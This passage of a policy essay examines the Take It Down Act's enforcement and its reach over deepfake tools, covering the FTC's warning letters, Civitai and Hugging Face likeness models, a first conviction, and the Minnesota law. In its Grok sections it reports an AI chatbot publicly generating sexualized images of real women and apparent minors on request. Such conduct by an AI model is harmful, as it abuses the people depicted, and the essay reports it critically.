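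Soon after the article appeared, Trump fired the FTC's Democratic commissioners. On the Lawfare podcast, Conner explained why this mattered for the Act. For years, members of both parties had been willing to give the FTC new powers because commissioners from both parties ran it and it was independent of the president. Conner called the firings illegal and thought they had ruined that arrangement. He also noted that the chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had said the agency would pursue its case against Facebook until Trump told him to stop. Franks warned that budget cuts could also leave the FTC unable to enforce the law against anyone.

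Musk has since left the government, which weakens Robertson's example more than the argument. The FTC's conduct in other areas gives the argument some support. In June 2026 it sued a transgender health nonprofit, a month after a federal court found that its investigation of the group violated the First Amendment, as Techdirt reported in a highly critical post. That case did not involve the Act, but the Act extends the FTC's authority to nonprofits, and Franks could not think of a nonprofit among the worst distributors of NCII.

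In the same month as Robertson's article, Indicator disagreed with the critics' priorities. It took Trump's promise to use the bill for himself "at face value," predicted that people would weaponize the law, and doubted that the FTC would act against X. But it also doubted that Trump needed this bill to pressure anyone, since he had got Meta to change its moderation rules before he took office.

Indicator mainly objects that the bill doesn't target the services that make deepfake nudes and profit from them. One such service, Deepswap, had an app in Google's store for years. Indicator argues that punishing distribution would lead to cases against teenagers rather than "the grown-up AI grifters" who sell them the tools. A removal duty also does little about pictures that pupils share in direct messages or show each other on a phone. Indicator still concluded that the bill might be "our best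 shot". Its argument is compatible with Robertson's, because an FTC that treated every platform fairly would still be policing copies while the apps produced new images.

### What the FTC has done

The FTC announced that Ferguson had written to 15 companies in the week before the 19 May 2026 deadline to remind them of their duties. The recipients included Meta, TikTok, X, Snapchat, Reddit, Apple, Google's parent company Alphabet, and the dating companies Match Group and Bumble. The letters urged them to make requests easy to submit, even for people without an account, according to the National Law Review. Robertson had thought the FTC would spare some of these companies, though the letters imposed no penalty. The FTC's first targets after the deadline were neither Trump's critics nor the largest platforms.

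JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites* (2026) reported that on 20 May the agency sent sterner letters to 12 "nudify" sites, which use AI to undress people in photographs. FTC staff wrote that they had reason to believe each site was a covered platform and had failed to set up a removal process. They gave the sites 48 hours to contact the agency about a plan to comply and warned of penalties of up to $53,088 per violation, but said the letters were not a formal finding. The complaint was about the missing removal process, so a site could apparently resolve it by adding a request form and honouring requests, while continuing to make the images.

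The maximum penalty could ruin a small site, but for a single image it would hardly affect a large company. If each ignored request counted as one violation, a hundred of them could cost about $5.3 million. No court has yet had to decide how to count violations.

The FTC does not appear to have announced any complaint or fine under the Act by early December 2026, or any investigation beyond the warning letters. In September it was still asking the public for reports in *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026). Its most closely related lawsuit came in October, when the FTC (2026) accused a company of misleading victims of sextortion (blackmail using intimate images) about its ability to identify and stop the criminals. A federal court temporarily halted the company's activities. The FTC did not present this as a Take It Down Act case.

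The FTC has gone six months without bringing a case, which fits Franks's "paper tiger" prediction. But the agency usually keeps its investigations confidential, so it may still be gathering complaints. The Justice Department, which handles criminal enforcement, has been more visibly active. It seized deepfake websites in June, according to TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026), and 404 Media reported the first criminal sentence under the Act in September.

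No one appears to have challenged the takedown provision in court. Franks had expected technology groups to ask for an injunction almost immediately, and hoped they would, because she considers the provision too broad and too vague for the First Amendment. The Congressional Research Service's *First Amendment Challenges to Regulation of Social Media* notes that opponents have challenged many state laws on social media on free speech grounds. Musk's AI company, xAI, sued in July 2026 over a Minnesota law against nudify apps. Techdirt reported that a judge refused to block that law at the last minute, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months to sue. The companies best placed to challenge the federal provision had endorsed it, which may explain why no one has sued, and the lack of a challenge from them is little indication of how a court would rule.

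### Evidence that would separate the two fears

Coverage of the provision has not included figures on how many requests platforms received, granted or refused, which would help to show whether they remove too much or too little. Meta, TikTok and Snap gave no numbers when the provision took effect. Meta told Feiner that it had already complied for several months, TikTok pointed to its reporting form and in-app tools, and Snap mentioned its investment in detection.

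Totals alone would not settle the question, because a platform that refuses half its requests may be ignoring victims or weeding out false claims. To measure over-removal, outside reviewers would need to check a random sample of granted requests and count how many concerned lawful posts or came from someone with no right to ask. To measure neglect, they would need to know how long each platform took to answer valid requests, and which ones it never answered. Helplines that file requests for victims could record this without the platforms' cooperation. Researchers can't repeat the Michigan audit with invented requests, because a valid request has to come from, or on behalf of, a real person who believes in good faith that the image is nonconsensual.

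Checking for selective enforcement also requires comparing the complaints the FTC receives about each company with the cases it brings. Robertson's argument would look very strong if X drew thousands of well-founded complaints and the FTC sued only Wikipedia, but much weaker if the agency fined X or Meta for ignoring ordinary victims.

Platforms could also remove too much and too little at the same time. A small forum with one moderator might delete whatever anyone reports, while a large company with political allies in Washington lets the 48-hour deadline pass. A single site could do both if false requests overwhelmed its staff, who might approve many without checking them and never reach a real victim's request.

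## Whether the law reaches the deepfakes that 404 Media documented

People can request a deepfake's removal only after someone has found a tool, made the image and published it. The tool may be a likeness model, a small AI model file trained to reproduce one real person's appearance, which its maker can share for others to use with an image generator. Or it may be an "undressing" app, which needs only one photograph of the person clothed. Stanford's Riana Pfefferkorn told Hendrix (2026), in *The Policy Implications of Grok's 'Mass Digital Undressing Spree'*, that most of these apps are wrappers around an openly available image model.

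The Act applies only after an image exists. It punishes publication and threats to publish, and it requires platforms to remove images on request. Sharing an AI model of someone's likeness, running an undressing app and making a fake for oneself are not offences under the Act. Much of 404 Media's reporting is about those earlier steps.

### Civitai and the likeness models

Civitai is a site where people share AI image models and generate pictures with them. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz led its funding. In December 2023, 404 Media reported on leaked chats from OctoML, the company that ran Civitai's image generator. OctoML executives had said that some of the output "could be categorized as child pornography". 404 Media also saw prompts for sexual images of real people.

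Both companies reacted within days, according to 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse*. Civitai began blocking prompts that combined certain celebrities' names with sexual terms, and automatically altered sexual prompts to keep children out of the results. OctoML added a filter against explicit images, then dropped Civitai as a customer. But in 404 Media's tests, the name filter stopped prompts about Taylor Swift while letting through sexual images of other celebrities, and Civitai soon told users it had found a possible replacement for OctoML. All of this happened about six months before Cruz introduced his bill.

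Civitai let users offer "bounties" for models and images they wanted. Celebrities were targets, but 404 Media's *Giant AI Platform Introduces Bounties for Nonconsensual Images of Real People* also reports at least one bounty for a private person with no significant public presence online. Likeness models are small add-on files called LoRAs, and Biometric Update's *AI platforms flippant about stopping deepfake porn* describes later research in which 86 percent of the deepfake requests on Civitai involved LoRAs. A model does more lasting damage than a picture because anyone who downloads it can make as many new images as they like.

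The larger change came in 2025, after payment companies objected. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reported that Civitai first banned several kinds of extreme content, stopped people from earning money on content showing real people, and made that content harder to find. That did not satisfy its card processor. 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reported that card payments would stop on 23 May. That day, four days after Trump signed the Act, Civitai announced a ban on all models designed to reproduce real people.

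404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* gives three causes for the ban. Civitai attributed it partly to new AI regulations in the United States and Europe, which presumably included the Act. 404 Media also cited its own reporting and pressure from payment processors, and predicted that the ban would "at least temporarily" hamper production of nonconsensual AI porn.

The Act probably deserves a small share of the credit for Civitai's ban. It did not make hosting a likeness model illegal, and its takedown provision was still a year from taking effect. The payment companies had already forced one round of changes and were about to cut off Civitai's income. In July 2025 a rival site, Tensor.Art, also restricted pornographic and celebrity models. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* again traced the decision to payment processors,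 calling them "the ultimate arbiter" of what people can easily publish. The law may still have had an indirect influence, since the processors themselves may have been worried about new legislation. But when 404 Media wrote about the Civitai ban again that July, it mentioned only the processors.

#### The copies on Hugging Face

404 Media returned to the subject because the banned models were still available. Civitai had given uploaders a short period before deletion, and users organised on the chat service Discord to save the files. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found more than 5,000 of them on Hugging Face, one of the most widely used sites for sharing AI tools. University of Zurich researchers Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic had calculated that Civitai deleted at least 50,000 such models, so roughly one in ten had reappeared on Hugging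 Face.

The uploaders had given the files bland names such as "Test model", so searching Hugging Face for a celebrity's name would not find them. A separate website indexed them. Users could enter a model's old name, old address or hash (the digital fingerprint of the file), and the site showed sample images and a link to the new copy. 404 Media's reporter entered details from the researchers' list of deleted models into the index and followed the links.

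Hugging Face did not respond to several requests for comment or to questions about whether it would moderate the models. Its rules banned sexual content "created without explicit consent" but did not explicitly forbid models of real people. 404 Media acknowledged that such models can have legitimate uses, such as mocking Vladimir Putin, whom two of the re-uploaded files depicted. But the vast majority of the files depicted female celebrities.

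The Act offers a woman in this position very little. She can ask a platform to remove an intimate image, but a model file is not an image, and the pictures on the index site would count only if they were intimate themselves. Platforms also have to look for identical copies of a reported image. This duty does not cover models, although Hugging Face could find identical copies of a model just as easily by using the archivists' hashes. Extending the duty to models would bring back the problem of over-removal, because a likeness model becomes abusive only when someone uses it that way.

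### The first conviction

The first successful prosecution under the Act's criminal provisions was of James Strahler, of Columbus, Ohio. He had more than 24 AI platforms and more than 100 web-based AI models on his phone, according to *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Ohio. Between December 2024 and June 2025 he harassed at least six women with real and AI-generated nude images of them. He sent fake pornographic videos of one woman to her co-workers. He told victims' mothers that he would circulate explicit images of their daughters unless the mothers sent nude photographs of themselves. He also used the faces of boys from his community to make sexual images.

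Strahler posted more than 700 images to a website dedicated to child sexual abuse, and investigators flagged another 2,400 images and videos on his phone. In April 2026 he pleaded guilty to publishing digital forgeries, to cyberstalking and to making obscene images of child sexual abuse. Only the forgery charge comes from the Act. In September a judge sentenced him to 15 years, which 404 Media reported was the first sentence for violating the Act.

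Most of Strahler's 15-year term must come from the other two charges, cyberstalking and obscenity. The Act's maximum for publishing a forgery is two years if it shows an adult and three if it shows a minor, so if his plea covered one such offence, the other charges account for at least 12 years. If the judge let the terms run at the same time, the Act may have added nothing to his time in prison. The Act also applied to only a small part of what Strahler did, because Trump signed it in May 2025 and the FBI's case led to Strahler's arrest in June.

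Prosecutors did not need a new law for the images of children. Pfefferkorn told Hendrix that using a computer to turn a picture of a real child into abuse material has been a federal crime for about 30 years, and that the Justice Department had already used the obscenity law in at least half a dozen AI cases. The Act added a charge that directly covers forged images of adults. Its value will be clearer in a case with no stalking and no children, such as a man who posts one fake nude of a former girlfriend. He would face at most two years, and prosecutors would have to decide whether that justified the work of tracing him. In Michigan Public's *Law enforcement is trying to combat abusive AI* (2026), experts warned that such cases are becoming harder to prosecute.

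The companies behind the tools on Strahler's phone committed no offence under the Act merely by supplying them.

### Grok and the images X made itself

The toolmaker and the publisher are much harder to separate with Grok, the chatbot built by Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok has an account on Musk's social network X, where users can give it instructions in public. In early May 2025, two weeks before Trump signed the Act, Maiberg (2025) reported in *Grok AI allegedly misused to 'Remove Clothes' from women's photos on X* that people were replying to women's photographs with the words "remove her clothes". Grok would post an altered picture of the woman in a bikini or lingerie, often directly beneath her original post. Kolina Koltai, a researcher at the investigative group Bellingcat, had alerted 404 Media to the practice.

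Grok refused to make people fully nude, and Maiberg acknowledged that most undressing apps produce more explicit pictures. He still considered Grok "particularly bad" because it was so easy to use and the result often appeared where the woman and her followers would see it. After the article came out, Grok began refusing requests to remove clothes, according to Digital Camera World's *Remove her clothes*.

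The refusals did not last. On Christmas Eve 2025, Musk encouraged users to try editing pictures with Grok, and within days many were asking it to undress women and girls. Reuters counted 102 such attempts in ten minutes. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) estimates that Grok made and publicly shared at least 1.8 million sexualized images of women. Minnesota's attorney general has cited a different estimate, about 3 million images in 11 days, including 23,000 that appeared to show children.

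404 Media was scathing about X but did not treat the episode as new. In *Grok's AI Sexual Abuse Didn't Come Out of Nowhere* (2026), Cole called it "an escalation of the way it's always been". She wrote that someone now occasionally goes to jail for making nonconsensual nudes, but "the industry is bigger than ever". When X began telling some users that image generation was for paying subscribers, 404 Media's *Masterful Gambit* described the move as an attempt to make money from the abuse. Anyone paying $8 a month could still have Grok publicly post sexualised pictures of strangers. X later said it had stopped the Grok account from editing real people into revealing clothes. According to Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men*, a reporter at The Verge then found that Grok would still undress men.

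#### Bikinis and the definition

Most of these pictures may fall outside the Act, because its definition of an intimate image generally requires nudity. In *Elon Musk is playing with fire*, Samir Jain of CDT told CyberScoop that a nude picture may be covered but a picture of someone in a bikini may not. CyberScoop suggested that women shown in bikinis could rely on the ban on digital forgeries instead, but that seems mistaken, because the Act defines a digital forgery as a kind of intimate image.

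Pfefferkorn was more hopeful. She told Padilla, in *Will Musk's Grok Be Held Accountable for Flood of Sexualized, Fake Images*, that many of the skimpiest pictures could be illegal, and urged people to request removal because platforms have a strong incentive to comply. Some users had asked for "very transparent" swimwear, or for women wearing only strings, and those results are much closer to being illegal. Her advice would help victims partly because X would remove doubtful images to be safe, which is the same caution that critics of the Act fear.

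One group of Grok images fits the definition better, although the women were clothed. In June 2025, users were asking Grok to cover women's faces in "glue" so that it looked like semen. In Spitfire News's *Is Grok liable for sexual harassment?*, Mary Anne Franks said she had insisted on including sexual fluids when she helped write model civil laws, because this form of harassment was common and often involved no nudity. Congress kept the wording about sexual fluids in the definition the Act uses.

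#### Who published the image

If a picture does qualify, the Act punishes whoever knowingly published it, but a user asked for the picture and Grok's account posted it. CyberScoop reported that the Justice Department could charge only the people writing the prompts, and not Musk or the company. Even that would require a court to accept that asking Grok for a picture in a public thread amounts to publishing it. Franks saw a plausible argument for prosecuting Grok itself, provided the law counts it as a person, but called the chance of such theories succeeding "pretty slim". xAI would be an easier defendant than Grok, since the law often treats companies as persons, but it would be difficult to prove that the company knew about a particular image when its software posted it automatically.

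Musk says the users are responsible. He warned in January that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it, and xAI has since sued users it says evaded Grok's safeguards.

The takedown provision avoids this argument, because a platform must remove a reported intimate image whoever posted it. But the provision was still more than four months from taking effect when Grok's images were spreading fastest. Senator Klobuchar wrote at the time that the Act would soon force X to change if it did not do so voluntarily. The Act now requires X to delete a reported picture and look for identical copies, but X can leave Grok's image tool unchanged. Grok can make another fake from the same photograph in seconds. Because that fake is not an identical copy, the woman pictured would have to find it and report it too, and X would again have 48 hours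 to respond.

Victims may do better in civil court. Several lawyers doubt that Section 230 immunity, which is meant for users' content, covers images made by a company's own AI. Ari Waldman, a law professor at the University of California, Irvine, said in Axios's *Grok's explicit images reveal AI's legal ambiguities* (2026) that the immunity "does not automatically apply to X". Jain saw "a good argument" that Grok had at least helped to create the images. A group of Tennessee teenagers sued xAI in March 2026, alleging that someone had used its tools to make nude images of them, according to Truthdig's *Legal Loopholes and Embrace of AI*. They could not sue under the Take It Down Act, which gives victims no right to do so.

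### Two laws aimed at earlier steps

The DEFIANCE Act, a bill the Senate passed on 13 January 2026 while the Grok images were in the news, would give victims of sexually explicit deepfakes a federal right to sue. They could bring a case against anyone who knowingly created or spread the fake, who requested and received it, or who kept it with the aim of passing it on. Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)*, a guide to the bill, gives the damages as $150,000, or $250,000 if the deepfake is connected to sexual assault, stalking or harassment. Victims would have ten years to sue and could do so under a pseudonym, and labelling the picture as fake would not be a defence.

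The DEFIANCE Act would cover the making of an image, which the Take It Down Act does not. A user who had Grok produce an explicit fake could be liable for requesting it, regardless of which account posted it. Digital rights advocates who distrust the Take It Down Act's takedown provision also support the bill. Fight for the Future's *Pass the DEFIANCE Act!* argues that the bill's specific wording protects online speech from censorship, and links to an endorsement by CDT. A court would decide whether a picture is lawful, so platforms would not have to guess within two days. However, a victim would have to identify the person responsible and pay for a lawsuit. One prominent victim told Spitfire News that her lawyer had advised against legal action because it would be slow and expensive and would draw attention to the images.

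The House has not voted on the bill. Paris Hilton, who says there are more than 100,000 explicit deepfakes of her online, went to the Capitol on 17 November to ask for a vote, as CBS News' *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote* reported. If the House does not act before this Congress ends, supporters will have to start again.

A Minnesota law that took effect on 1 August 2026 regulates nudification tools. It forbids website operators, software developers and others from letting users create realistic images of an identifiable person that show an intimate body part not visible in the original photograph. Companies face civil penalties of up to $500,000, and victims can sue. Legislators passed the law by 197 votes to 1, according to *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026).

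xAI sued on 27 July, arguing that the law violates the First Amendment. It calculated that a company whose users made 100,000 prohibited images could owe $50 billion, and said the ban might cover shirtless men and harmless pictures of people in swimwear, as TechSpot's *xAI loses legal battle against Minnesota nudification law* reported. If xAI is right about swimwear, Minnesota's law would apply to many of the Grok pictures that the federal Act misses, but it would also forbid a good deal that harms nobody.

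Judge Donovan Frank twice refused to block Minnesota's nudification law. In the second ruling, on 4 September, he found that the balance of harms "tips steeply in favor of the State". Grok had already changed in Minnesota by then, according to *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok* (Ticong, 2026). On 2 October, a federal appeals court put the law on hold while xAI's challenge continues (MPR News, *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit*, 2026). The order was one sentence long and gave no reasons (Bot Mutiny, *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals*, 2026), so it gives little indication of whether a ban on the tools can survive the First Amendment.
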